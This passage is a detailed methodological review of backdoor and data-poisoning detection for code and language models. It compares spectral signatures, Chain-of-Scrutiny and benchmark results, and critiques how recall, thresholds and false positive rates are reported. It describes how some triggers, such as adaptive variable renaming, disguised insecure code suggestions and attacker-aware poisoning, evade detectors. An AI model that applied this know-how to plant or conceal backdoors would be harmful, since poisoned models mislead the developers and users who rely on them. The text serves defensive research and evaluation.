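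The defender chooses the representation, k and the share of samples to remove. The original method used k = 1. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used k = 10 and removed a share of samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate, or 7.5% of a dataset with 5% poisoned samples. Researchers know this rate because they poisoned the data themselves, but a real defender has to guess it.

### What the removal share does to recall

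Suppose a share e of the samples is poisoned and a defender removes a share r of all samples. If the defender picks at random, each poisoned sample has a probability r of being removed, so the expected recall is r. A perfect detector would remove the poisoned samples first, reaching the maximum possible recall of min(1, r/e) and precision of min(1, e/r). For any detector, precision equals recall × e/r.

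The table applies this to 10,000 samples, of which 100 (1%) are poisoned.

| Share removed | Samples removed | Recall if random | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 150 | 1.5% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 15% | 100% | 6.7% |

Even a perfect detector discards 50 clean samples at a removal share of 1.5%, and 1,400 at 15%.

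These limits help to interpret *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, in which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed a trigger to evade detection. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had used dead code, which never runs, as a trigger. Their fixed trigger is always the same piece of dead code, while their grammatical trigger is drawn at random from a set of similar pieces. Yang and colleagues' adaptive trigger renames a function's variables, using different names for each function. They pick names that push a small separate model towards the attacker's output.

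Yang and colleagues define their detection rate as the share of removed samples that are poisoned, which is precision. When they removed 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, precision couldn't exceed 66.7%, yet they report rates of up to 99.7%. The figures must therefore be recall, the share of poisoned samples that were removed.

Some of these recalls are lower than chance. On code summarisation, where the model describes a function in a sentence, the detector removed 5% of the data but caught only 1.2% to 1.8% of the samples with adaptive triggers. Random removal would have caught about 5%. The detector gave these samples lower scores than typical clean code, which made them less likely to be removed.

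### The representation and k

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared two representations, the encoder output and the context vectors. The encoder output is the summary of the input that the first half of a model passes to the second half. Context vectors are weighted mixtures of the encoded input, one for each word the model outputs, and each sample gets the score of its most suspicious vector. The table shows recall on a Java dataset with the fixed trigger, one fixed target output and a poisoning rate of 1%. Seq2seq takes code as a sequence of tokens, while code2seq takes it as paths through the code's syntax tree.

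| Model | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 99.6% | 0% |
| Code2seq | 0% | 64.5% |

Encoder output was the better representation for detecting poisoned examples in seq2seq, but using it on code2seq detected none. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi explain that code2seq's encoder output is an average over many paths, so it contains little information, and the model relies mainly on its context vectors. At a poisoning rate of 5%, context vectors worked on both models, with a recall of 100% on seq2seq and 96.9% on code2seq.

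The effect of k is less regular. In several of their tests with context vectors, recall was low at k = 1 and rose sharply but unevenly with more directions, especially at low poisoning rates. They chose k = 10 to balance recall against the amount of computation.

Yang and colleagues found that increasing k from 1 to 2 could raise or lower recall when they removed 7.5% of a dataset with 5% poisoned samples. Recall rose from 42% to 97% for grammatical triggers in function naming, but fell from 15% to 3% for adaptive triggers in code summarisation.

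### Testing 28 configurations

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested these settings in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They combined seven values of k from 1 to 50, representations from two code models (CodeBERT and CodeT5) and removal shares of 10% and 15%, which gives 28 configurations. They ran each configuration in nine attack scenarios, which paired fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The task was summarising Python functions, and every attack had an ASR of 100% without a defence.

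After each of the 252 runs, they retrained the model and measured the ASR under defence (ASR-D). The table shows the results for the default configuration, then for the best one they found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

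The most striking case was the grammatical trigger at 5%, where the ASR-D fell from 100% to 4.29%. Le and colleagues conclude that the default is suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, and that the best configurations lower the ASR-D in those six by an average of 41.67 points. Their results show a lower ASR-D in only five of them, with an average reduction of 50 points. The sixth is apparently the adaptive trigger at 1%, where both configurations left an ASR-D of 0% and only the quality of the summaries differed.

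A defender also couldn't have identified the best configuration in advance. Le and colleagues chose it after measuring the ASR-D of all 28, and picking the lowest of many results favours lucky training runs. The test sets also appear to be small, since 4.29% is 3 out of 70. Sampling error on 70 inputs could not produce a fall from 100% to 4%, but it could easily account for the one-point difference at 10%.

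The default setting is also unclear. Le and colleagues define it as k = 10 with removal of 1.5 times the poisoning rate, which would be 1.5%, 7.5% and 15% of the data in the three groups of scenarios. But the only removal shares they list as tested are 10% and 15%. If the default removed at least 10% of the data at a poisoning rate of 1%, it was much more aggressive than the setting in earlier papers. That could explain why they found the lowest poisoning rate easiest to defend against, while Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that detection generally improved as the rate rose.

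Removing so much data did little harm to the quality of the summaries. Their BLEU score usually changed by less than a point from a baseline of 17.7. Losing 15% of the data could do more harm to a model with less to spare.

Le and colleagues recommend a large k for low poisoning rates and a small k for high ones. The evidence for a large k at low rates is strong. At a 1% poisoning rate, the average ASR-D was 98% for k of 3 or less and 11% for k of 10 or more, which fits the variance argument above. Very little evidence supports using a small k at high rates. At 5%, the averages were 76% for small k and 82% for large k, with margins of error of 10 to 12 points, and at 10% they differed by less than 2 points.

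### Why recall can mislead about the remaining backdoor

Retraining a model for every configuration takes a lot of computing time. Le and colleagues needed 1,260 hours on A100 GPUs, or about five hours per run. Most researchers therefore pick a configuration by its recall, assuming that removing more poisoned samples leaves a weaker backdoor.

To test this assumption, Le and colleagues ranked their runs by recall and by how far the defence lowered the ASR. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also tested the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of remaining samples that are clean, and proposed it as a replacement for recall.

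| Runs compared | Recall | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 1% poisoned | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5% poisoned | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| 10% poisoned | 0.01 | 0.57 |

When researchers compare different poisoning rates, NPV has an obvious advantage. It can be written as

NPV = 1 − e(1 − recall)/(1 − r)

If the detector removes 15% of the training data with a recall of 95%, about 0.06% of the remaining data is poisoned when the original rate was 1%, and about 0.6% when it was 10%. Recall is the same in both cases, but the model is retrained on ten times as many poisoned samples.

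This advantage should largely disappear when the poisoning rate is constant. If the removal share is constant too, NPV and recall rank runs identically. Within each poisoning rate, Le and colleagues varied the removal share only between 10% and 15%, so the two metrics can rank a pair of runs differently only if the shares of poison those runs missed differ by less than about 6%. The gap between −0.05 and 0.57 is therefore surprisingly large. It could arise if, in many configurations, the extra 5% of data removed contained poison only at the rate expected by chance. Recall would then rise slightly, while NPV and the backdoor stayed about the same.

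Some of their other results suggest that NPV can be misleading. At a poisoning rate of 5% with 15% of the data removed, the best NPVs were 99.83% for the fixed trigger, 99.69% for the grammatical one and 99.67% for the adaptive one. The lowest ASR-Ds for these triggers were 28%, 4% and 0%, so the fixed trigger had the cleanest dataset but the strongest remaining backdoor. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptive triggers are harder to plant with few samples. If that is right, NPV can't be used to compare different triggers.

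They also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at a poisoning rate of 1%. With the grammatical trigger, raising k from 10 to 50 cut the ASR-D from 100% to 50%, but the NPV stayed at 99.9568%. This model's ASR-D values could all have come from test sets with eight or fewer triggered inputs, so neither the drop in ASR-D nor its mismatch with the NPV is reliable.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's older results are a clearer example. They attacked code2seq with a backdoor that adds the word "new" to the correct function name, at a poisoning rate of 10%. They then used context vectors to remove 97.7% of the samples with fixed triggers and 97.6% of those with grammatical triggers. After retraining, the attack succeeded on 20.3% of inputs with the fixed trigger and 0.1% of those with the grammatical one. Because the poisoning rate was the same and the removal shares were nearly the same, the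 NPVs must also have been almost identical, so neither removal share nor NPV would have predicted this difference.

Replacing recall with NPV therefore improves comparisons across poisoning rates, but it doesn't replace retraining. Recall and NPV both require knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare settings on a benchmark, but a defender can't calculate either for an unfamiliar dataset.

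### Four papers, four verdicts

Two more papers are part of the disagreement over code models. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) attacked a code-completion model so that it suggests insecure code in files containing a certain comment, such as a licence notice. They disguised the insecure code in the training samples. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code with insecure code and used no trigger, so strictly speaking there was no backdoor.

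| Paper | Model | Representation | k | Share removed | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi | Seq2seq, code2seq | Encoder output or context vectors | 10 | 1.5 × poisoning rate | Dead code, 1–10% | Recall above 90% in most settings with the better representation |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeBERT | Encoder output | 1–3 | 1 or 1.5 × poisoning rate | Renamed variables, 5% | Recall 1–41% |
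| Rubel and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | Last hidden layer, averaged over tokens | 1 | 2% | Comment as trigger, about 2.5% | Recall above 50% for most attacks |
| Improta | CodeBERT, CodeT5+, AST-T5 | Encoder output | Not stated | About 10% | Insecure code without a trigger, 5–20% | Best F1 of 0.34 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The poisoning rate for Rubel and colleagues and the removal share for Improta are inferred from the reported precision and recall.

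The trigger explains most of the gap between the 2020 and 2023 papers. Yang and colleagues also tested the older triggers on CodeBERT. On code summarisation, with 7.5% of the data removed, they caught more than 99% of the samples with either kind of dead code, but between 2% and 15% of those with adaptive triggers under the same settings. The high recall reported in 2020 therefore carried over to a newer model but not to the new trigger. It is unclear whether k = 10 would have done better, because their published comparison stops at k = 3. Le and colleagues nevertheless cite Yang and colleagues' paper as an example of the default k = 10.

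Le and colleagues found the fixed trigger harder to stop than the adaptive one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, their default defence stopped the adaptive trigger completely but left the fixed trigger with an ASR-D of 98%. Yang and colleagues, who also attacked CodeBERT on summaries of Python functions, found the opposite, with an ASR-D of 96% for the adaptive trigger and 8% for the fixed one.

For the fixed trigger, the two papers may differ only on the meaning of ASR-D. Yang and colleagues also ran the detector on the test inputs and counted every flagged input as a failed attack. If the detector flagged 92% of the inputs with fixed triggers, the ASR-D would be at most 8%, even if the backdoor fully survived retraining. Their ASR-D for the fixed trigger was between 8.1% and 8.3% on all three victim models, as expected if the shared filter determined the result.

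The different results for the adaptive trigger are harder to explain this way, because Yang and colleagues removed so few of the poisoned samples, while Le and colleagues' best NPV of 99.67% implies that they removed about 94% of theirs. The papers differ in k, in the share of samples removed and in whether they tried CodeT5's representation, which on average did better than CodeBERT's against adaptive triggers. Any of these could contribute, as could differences in how each team implemented the trigger.

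The recall that Rubel and colleagues reported in 2024 looks mediocre partly because only 2% of the samples were removed. About 2.5% were poisoned, so even a perfect detector could have caught at most 80% of them. For most of the attacks, removing about 3% of the samples was enough to catch 80% of the poisoned ones. The exception was an attack in which numbers in the trigger specify the code to suggest. Catching as many there required removing 67% of the data.

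However, the detector was probably responding to near-duplicate files rather than the trigger. Rubel and colleagues had made their poisoned data by copying a few dozen files about 70 times each with small changes. They noticed that the unaltered originals scored about as high as the poisoned copies, while other clean files containing the trigger scored low. When they repeated the test with almost no near-duplicates, removing 2% of the data caught only 1.6% of the poisoned samples, and catching 80% of them required removing 86% of the data. Both results are slightly worse than removing data at random.

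The near-duplicates may also explain why Rubel and colleagues, unlike Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, saw no significant gain in precision from a larger k. Large groups of copies could dominate the first direction, so that using more directions adds little. The detector can also find samples that aren't duplicates, since earlier teams caught grammatical triggers, which vary from sample to sample, in otherwise ordinary code.

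Improta's 2025 result, an F1 of 0.34, comes from CodeT5+ with 20% of the data poisoned, where precision was 50% and recall 25%. The detector flagged only 10% of the samples, so its recall could not exceed 50%. With that limit, a perfect detector would have had an F1 of 0.67, and random flagging would have had about 0.13. The detector did better than chance on CodeT5+, but on CodeBERT it caught 2% of the poisoned samples, when chance would have caught 10%.

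Improta attributes the poor results to the missing trigger and, for CodeBERT, to weak representations. Her use of the encoder's output as the representation is another likely reason. Her models generate code from written descriptions, which she left unchanged. The encoder processes only the description, so its output contains no direct trace of the insecure code. In the earlier experiments on naming and summarising functions, the trigger was in the code that the encoder received. Context vectors, which depend on the code the model generates, might have done better, but she didn't test them.

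Her training set was also small, with about 1,200 samples compared with 300,000 for Yang and colleagues. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, could still detect poisoned samples in the same data, with an F1 of 0.70 at the 20% poisoning rate.

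## What counts as a detection: denominators, thresholds and clean controls

The spectral signatures method removes a preset share of the data, which limits its recall. For detectors that inspect inputs, recall also depends on which inputs the experimenters count. Suppose they add a trigger to 400 questions and the backdoor fires on 320 of them. A detector flags 288 of those 320 and 16 of the other 80. Its recall is 304/400 = 76% over all triggered inputs but 288/320 = 90% over successful attacks, and researchers could report either number as the true positive rate (TPR).

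If a is the attack success rate (ASR), s the share of successful attacks that the detector flags and f the share of failed attacks that it flags, then

recall over all triggered inputs = a·s + (1 − a)·f

In the example, this recall is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, or 76%. Failed attacks usually give a detector less to find, so a weaker backdoor lowers this recall even if the detector still catches successful attacks equally well. If the ASR were 50% and s and f stayed the same, this recall would drop to 55%, while recall over successful attacks would still be 90%.

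Both definitions are useful. Someone trying to expose a malicious service wants to catch every triggered input, because even a failed attack is evidence. A user who only wants to avoid manipulated answers is not harmed when a failed attack goes undetected.

### Two denominators in one table

Li and colleagues define TPR as the share of triggered inputs that the defender detects, which implies the larger denominator, but some of their GPT-3.5 results for Chain-of-Scrutiny (CoS) and its rivals seem to use the smaller one. They don't report the number of test questions, but all the ASRs for GPT-3.5 are multiples of 0.25%, which fits 400 questions. On MMLU the ASR was 83.5%, which would be 334 successful attacks out of 400. The table shows which whole numbers of detections would produce each reported TPR.

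| Method | Reported TPR | Detections out of 400 | Detections out of 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.96% | None fits | 70 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 68.56% | None fits | 229 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 79.34% | None fits | 265 |
| Auto-CoT | 22.50% | 90 | None fits |
| ONION | 31.75% | 127 | None fits |

A random percentage with two decimals has about a 3% chance of matching a whole number out of 334, so the chance of three such matches is roughly 1 in 27,000. The results on CSQA, with 315 successful attacks, show the same pattern. The TPRs for Reasoning and CoS match 111 and 268 out of 315 but no whole number out of 400, while the TPR for Auto-CoT matches a whole number only out of 400. The other two TPRs match whole numbers out of both 315 and 400, so they aren't evidence for either denominator.

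The percentages for the other two benchmarks fit the number of successful attacks less well. On ARC, which had 324 successful attacks, the percentage for zero-shot chain of thought fits 252 out of 324. The percentages for Reasoning and CoS don't fit a denominator of 324 or 400, but both fit 336. On AQuA, which had 314 successful attacks, the percentages for zero-shot chain of thought and CoS fit 314, but the one for Reasoning fits neither 314 nor 400. GPT-3.5 ran at a temperature of 1, so if Li and colleagues generated new original answers for some methods, the number of successful attacks would have varied a little from run to run. That could explain a denominator of 336 instead of 324 on ARC. But the match on 336 is weak evidence, because two unrelated percentages of this kind have about a one-in-eight chance of sharing some denominator between 300 and 400.

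Li and colleagues may also have dropped some inputs for other reasons, such as replies that the judge couldn't interpret. The false positive rates (FPRs) of CoS on GPT-3.5 and Gemini don't fit a denominator of 400 either, and excluding failed attacks can't explain that, because clean inputs involve no attacks. But dropped replies would not easily explain why the denominators on MMLU and CSQA exactly match the number of successful attacks. The whole reconstruction is inferred from rounded percentages, so it doesn't establish an error, and only the original outputs could confirm it.

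If CoS did catch 265 of 334 successful attacks on MMLU, its recall over all 400 triggered inputs depends on how many of the 66 failed attacks it also flagged. Recall would be 66.25% if it flagged none of them, 82.75% if it flagged them all, and about 71% if it flagged them at the same rate as clean inputs (28%).

One of the Llama 3 results suggests a higher figure. On ARC, CoS had a TPR of 87.25%, while the ASR was 72.75%. With 400 questions, CoS flagged 349 inputs but only 291 attacks succeeded, so it flagged at least 58 of the 109 failed attacks (53%), compared with 18% of clean inputs. The attacker's rule is still in the prompt when an attack fails, so the model may mention the rule in its reasoning or switch to the attacker's option at the second attempt. If CoS also flagged 53% of failed attacks on MMLU with GPT-3.5, its recall there would be about 75%.

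The main conclusion about CoS still holds after this correction, since even 66% is about twice ONION's recall, but smaller differences don't hold up. For example, Auto-CoT seems to beat the Reasoning prompt by 1.5 points on MMLU, but the Reasoning prompt's recall over all 400 inputs could be anywhere from 17.5% to 34%. The correction also changes comparisons between victim models. Every attack on GPT-4 succeeded, so recall is 86% under both definitions. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is about 7 points counting only successful attacks, and probably 11 to 15 points counting all triggered inputs.

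### Thresholds tuned on known poison

Experimenters know which items contain a backdoor, so they can choose the threshold that best separates those items from clean ones. A defender who faces an unknown attack can't do this. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has only a small set of clean inputs. With these, the defender can set a threshold by its false positive rate but not by its recall.

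An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Suppose a detector's scores for clean inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for triggered inputs have the same distribution, except that the mean is 2 under a strong attack and 1 under a weak one. One team fixes the threshold to flag 5% of clean inputs. Another chooses a new threshold for each attack to maximize recall minus FPR.

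| Threshold | Strong attack: recall / FPR | Weak attack: recall / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on clean inputs | 64% / 5% | 26% / 5% |
| Tuned to each attack | 84% / 16% | 69% / 31% |

The detector is the same in all four cases. Tuning raises recall by 20 points for the strong attack and 43 for the weak one, which hides most of the drop in recall between the two. If the second team reports only recall, its detector will look better and more robust.

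Tuning and testing on the same items adds a further bias. Take a useless detector that assigns random scores to n backdoored and n clean models. At the threshold that looks best on those models, recall will exceed FPR by an average of

(4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / 2n

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. The average gap is 17 points with 20 models of each kind and 8 points with 100. Testing the chosen threshold on new models removes this bias, though not the first one if the new models carry the same attack.

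A threshold set from only a few clean inputs can also be unreliable. If a defender has 20 clean inputs and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, the expected FPR on new inputs is 1/21, or about 5%, but in 95% of cases the actual FPR will be between 0.1% and 17%. Two teams that follow this procedure with different clean samples can end up with very different recalls.

### Missing clean controls

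Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all published defences because they were tested only on backdoored models and have no reported false positive rates for clean ones. They don't give a count, so the criticism is a general impression of the field, not a survey result. It doesn't apply to some of the experiments described here, such as the TrojAI round, which included clean models.

For detectors that inspect inputs, Pichler and colleagues list the four possible combinations of model and input and the correct verdict for each.

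| | Input without trigger | Input with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Pass | Left out as unrealistic |
| Backdoored model | Pass | Flag |

A full test therefore needs two false positive rates, one for clean models and one for compromised models. Li and colleagues measured only the rate for clean models, while the experiments that Pichler and colleagues criticise included only the rate for compromised ones.

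The false positive rate (FPR) on a poisoned dataset can differ widely from the FPR on a clean one. A defender who uses spectral signatures to remove 15% of a dataset will remove 15% whether or not it contains any poison. If 10% of the samples are poisoned and the detector catches 95% of them, its FPR is (0.15 − 0.095) / 0.9, or about 6%. On a clean dataset, the FPR is 15%, but an experimenter who tests only poisoned datasets would report the 6%.

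Testing a clean model on inputs that contain the trigger is also a useful control, although Pichler and colleagues leave this combination out and users would rarely encounter it. If a detector flags a strange word such as "cf" just as often on a clean model, it is responding to the word, not the backdoor. The "BadMagic" control model of Petrowitsch and colleagues served a similar purpose.

### Base rates

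Even when a paper measures the FPR, readers can overestimate how often an alarm is correct if backdoors are much rarer in practice than in the test set. Suppose 1% of models are backdoored and a detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Among 10,000 models, it will flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its precision is 90 / 1,080, or 8.3%, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. In a benchmark where half the models are backdoored, only one in ten would be.

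Adding a second detector with the same error rates and rejecting only models that both flag would raise precision to 45% but lower recall to 81%. These figures assume that the detectors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because unusual training could trigger both.

A single detector with 90% recall would need an FPR of about 0.9% to reach 50% precision. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is about 3/n. To show an FPR this low, a team would therefore need to test the detector on around 330 clean models without a false alarm.

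The meta classifier that Yan and colleagues tested on TrojAI's sentiment models flagged none of the 70 clean models. With so few clean models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 4.2%. At that rate, and with its recall of 69%, its precision could be as low as 14% if 1% of models were backdoored. The 1% is only an illustration, because researchers don't know the real share.

### Can a detector work against every backdoor?

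Pichler and colleagues also ask whether any detector could keep its error rate low without assumptions about the attack. In their setting, a fair coin decides whether a model is trained on N clean samples or on a mixture in which a fixed share comes from a different, backdoored distribution. The detector must determine which. Its error is the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate, so a detector that flags everything has an error of 50%, no better than guessing.

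They prove the result for a detector with far more information than a real defender has, namely the full training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If this detector can't succeed, one that receives only the trained model and some clean samples can't either. For an error of at most α against every permitted backdoor, the number of training samples must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (βK − 1) ln(1/2α) )

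K is the number of possible samples, such as the number of possible images of a given size. β sets how much the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. If K is infinite, the error is always 50%.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 60 samples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and about 10⁹ for a table of census records. For MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, it is 10⁹⁴².

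The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose all K possible samples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random subset of βK samples and draws all the poisoned samples from it. The only clue is that poisoned samples repeat more often than clean ones would. When N is much smaller than √(βK), the training set will probably contain no repeats, and nobody can distinguish it from clean data.

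This is a worst case, and real images and sentences are very different from uniform random draws. The definition also doesn't require the backdoor to work. An attacker who repeats a random subset of the data might produce a model that behaves normally, so the theorem's undetectable backdoors include some that don't need to be detected.

Pichler and colleagues partly address this with a small example in which the attack does change the classifier. Their detector projects each sample onto one direction and tests whether the projected values follow the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction moves samples and flips their labels without changing that distribution. In a dataset of 150 points with a poisoning rate of 50%, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, although the poison had moved the classifier's decision boundary. The example shows that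 an attacker can evade one simple detector whose design they know, but not that a useful backdoor can evade every detector at once.

They accept that detectors can work against particular attacks and conclude that designers have to build in assumptions about the attacker or the data. On that view, a detector has a separate recall for each type of attack, and a fall in recall on a new trigger may simply mean that the trigger breaks one of the detector's assumptions.

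### A different quantity called recall

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where "recall" meant similarity to the planted triggers, participants submitted 20 guesses of 5 to 50 tokens for each target string, which had ten true triggers. Maloyan and colleagues give the formula for target i as

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ_{y ∈ Yᵢ} max_{x ∈ Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y)

where Yᵢ is the set of true triggers and Xᵢ the set of guesses. The final score is the average over all the targets.

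The denominator is the number of true triggers, as in ordinary recall, but the numerator is a sum of similarities instead of a count of triggers recovered. A participant who recovered one of ten triggers perfectly and scored 0.08 on each of the others would have a recall of 0.172, the same as one who scored 0.172 on all ten and recovered none. The formula also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, because only the closest guess to each trigger counts. Participants therefore benefit from submitting 20 varied guesses, and Maloyan and colleagues describe a filter that discarded guesses too similar to ones already chosen for the same target.

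The search method affected the other score, REASR, much more. REASR measures whether the guesses produce the target output. The published code for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to make the target more likely, scored 0.068 on REASR and 0.109 on recall. The winning team's improved version scored 0.987 on REASR but only 0.167 on recall. The organisers ranked participants by the average of the two scores, so a team could win without identifying any triggers.

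Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, tested whether the planted triggers were the best strings by GCG's standard. Their team, which won the track for the smaller model, started the search at each known trigger to see whether it moved to a different string. The search stayed at the trigger for only about 33% of the triggers in the final model and 5.5% in the practice model. For most triggers, a nearby string produced the target more reliably than the planted one, so a search for the most effective string would tend to move away from the true trigger even if it started there. ToxScreen's look-up avoided this problem only because its list of candidates included the planted trigger.

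Straznickas and colleagues produced every target on their own system, but their official REASR scores were 97% and 98%. They attribute the difference to a change in batch size, which slightly alters the results of 16-bit calculations.

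## The same detector in different papers

Researchers run other teams' published detectors as baselines, so an established detector has scores in many papers by people who did not design it. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from nine AI and security conferences and found that a typical paper compares its method with five or six earlier ones. The five most common baselines all date from 2021 or earlier. If a baseline's scores depended mainly on the method itself, they would be similar from paper to paper.

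### What the 183 papers tested

Most defence papers use easy image datasets. In their introduction, Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In their conclusion, they give the same figure for defences tested *only* on those two. The first version is more likely to be right, because most papers use three datasets. About 20% of the papers include ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

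About 80% of the papers come with source code, so other teams can often rerun the methods, but the published numbers are harder to compare. The ASR appears in about 65% of AI conference papers and 80% of security conference papers, but clean accuracy appears in only 48% and 39%, respectively. A defence can lower the ASR by ruining the model, and a reader who sees only the ASR would count this as a success.

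The review also supports Pichler and colleagues' complaint about missing clean controls. In most of the papers, the researchers don't discuss what their defence does when there is no backdoor, although this omission has become less common.

### Sixteen defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, four model architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, plus runs without poison. They kept the default settings in each defence's official code. For most defences they measured remaining ASR and clean accuracy, not recall, so the results show whether a defence still works in a new setting but not how many of the poisoned items it finds.

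On MNIST, NAD, which repairs a trained model, and PDB, which works during training, both did well against the three attacks that Abad and colleagues highlight. With either method, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 10% to 18% and clean accuracy was 92% to 99%. On CIFAR-100, their average ASR was 20% to 37%, depending on the poisoning rate, and clean accuracy was 60% to 66%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD destroyed the model's accuracy and PDB produced no usable result.

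Metasift, which operates on the data before training, showed the opposite pattern. It was the only method that worked on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR of 1% or less and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy never exceeded 13%, so a researcher who tested only on that dataset would have dismissed it.

However, the dataset may not be the direct cause. With no poisoned data, Metasift's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 12.6%, while another defence, BadExpert, kept it at 82.4%. Metasift itself was therefore damaging the model, possibly because a default setting doesn't suit CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues say that using the defaults probably led them to underestimate several defences. Their experiments realistically test what happens when someone downloads a method and runs it unchanged, but a team that tuned each method for each dataset might rank the methods differently.

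Results also varied with architecture. On CIFAR-100, a method called Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but left it at about 51% on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

To summarise how far each defence's results vary across datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the mean absolute difference score (MADS). For each experimental setting, they take the ASR on each dataset, calculate the mean μ, and average the distances from it:

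MADS = average of |ASR on dataset i − μ| over all datasets and settings

A defence with ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% on the three datasets has a mean of 30% and a MADS of (20 + 10 + 30) / 3 = 20 points. A low score means that the ASR is consistent across datasets, but that doesn't always mean the defence is reliable. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB all scored near zero. The first two had a clean accuracy of almost zero on ImageNet-1K, and a model that can't classify anything may not respond to a trigger either. PDB failed on ImageNet-1K altogether, so its score leaves out the hardest dataset.

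Results also varied between runs of the same setting. Abad and colleagues ran the 2017 BadNets attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. Two teams that each ran such a defence once could therefore report quite different ASRs without either making a mistake.

A smaller case study by Abad and colleagues did measure detection, testing Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on ten poisoned models. The detectors generally caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, which leaves the labels of its poisoned samples unchanged. Ten models are enough to show a contrast this large, but too few to show a modest difference between detectors. A detector that caught eight of the ten would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 49% to 94% for its detection rate.

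Abad and colleagues write that the drop in performance on harder datasets and attacks contradicts published claims, which is too strong for many of the papers. They did not test on CIFAR-10, the most common dataset in the field, so they could not directly check the results that most researchers published. If a defence works on CIFAR-10 but fails on ImageNet-1K, the failure contradicts a claim that it works in general, but not the original CIFAR-10 result.

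### BackdoorBench

In an earlier project, *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such differences by implementing 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers in one codebase, with a shared procedure for preparing data, planting backdoors and measuring results. They argue that researchers had been comparing new methods with too few old ones, on too few models and datasets, partly because the old methods were hard to implement or reproduce.

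The benchmark contains 11,492 evaluations of an attack against a defence, about 22% of the 51,200 needed to test every combination (20 attacks × 32 defences × 5 poisoning rates × 4 models × 4 datasets). The rest are unlikely to be run soon because such experiments take so long. In the study by Abad and colleagues, the successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time, and several ImageNet-1K runs stopped at a time limit of 10 or 24 hours.

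A shared benchmark makes it easier to see why two results differ, because the code for everything else is the same. But it can't show how a detector behaves outside the benchmark, and both of these projects cover only images. For language models, the evidence comes mostly from individual papers that reuse a detector, and Chain-of-Scrutiny (CoS) is one example.

### Chain-of-Scrutiny on BadChain

When Li and colleagues tested CoS against their version of BadChain with "cf" as the trigger, its recall ranged from 38% with Gemini on the last-letter task to 77% with GPT-4o on arithmetic problems.

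*ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new attack on language models that reason step by step and compares it with older attacks, including BadChain. The paper uses CoS as a baseline and reports that it detected 48.3% of the BadChain samples. This is within the range that Li and colleagues reported, so at first sight the result seems to have replicated.

| | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
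|---|---|---|
| Victim models | GPT-4o and Gemini | Open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Last letters, arithmetic | Arithmetic, algebra, formal logic, commonsense |
| Trigger | "cf" | Apparently ordinary phrases |
| What counts as a flag | On last letters, mentioning a trigger or special rule | A contradiction between the steps and the answer |
| Detection rate | 38–77% | 48.3% |
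| False positive rate | 0–1% | None given |
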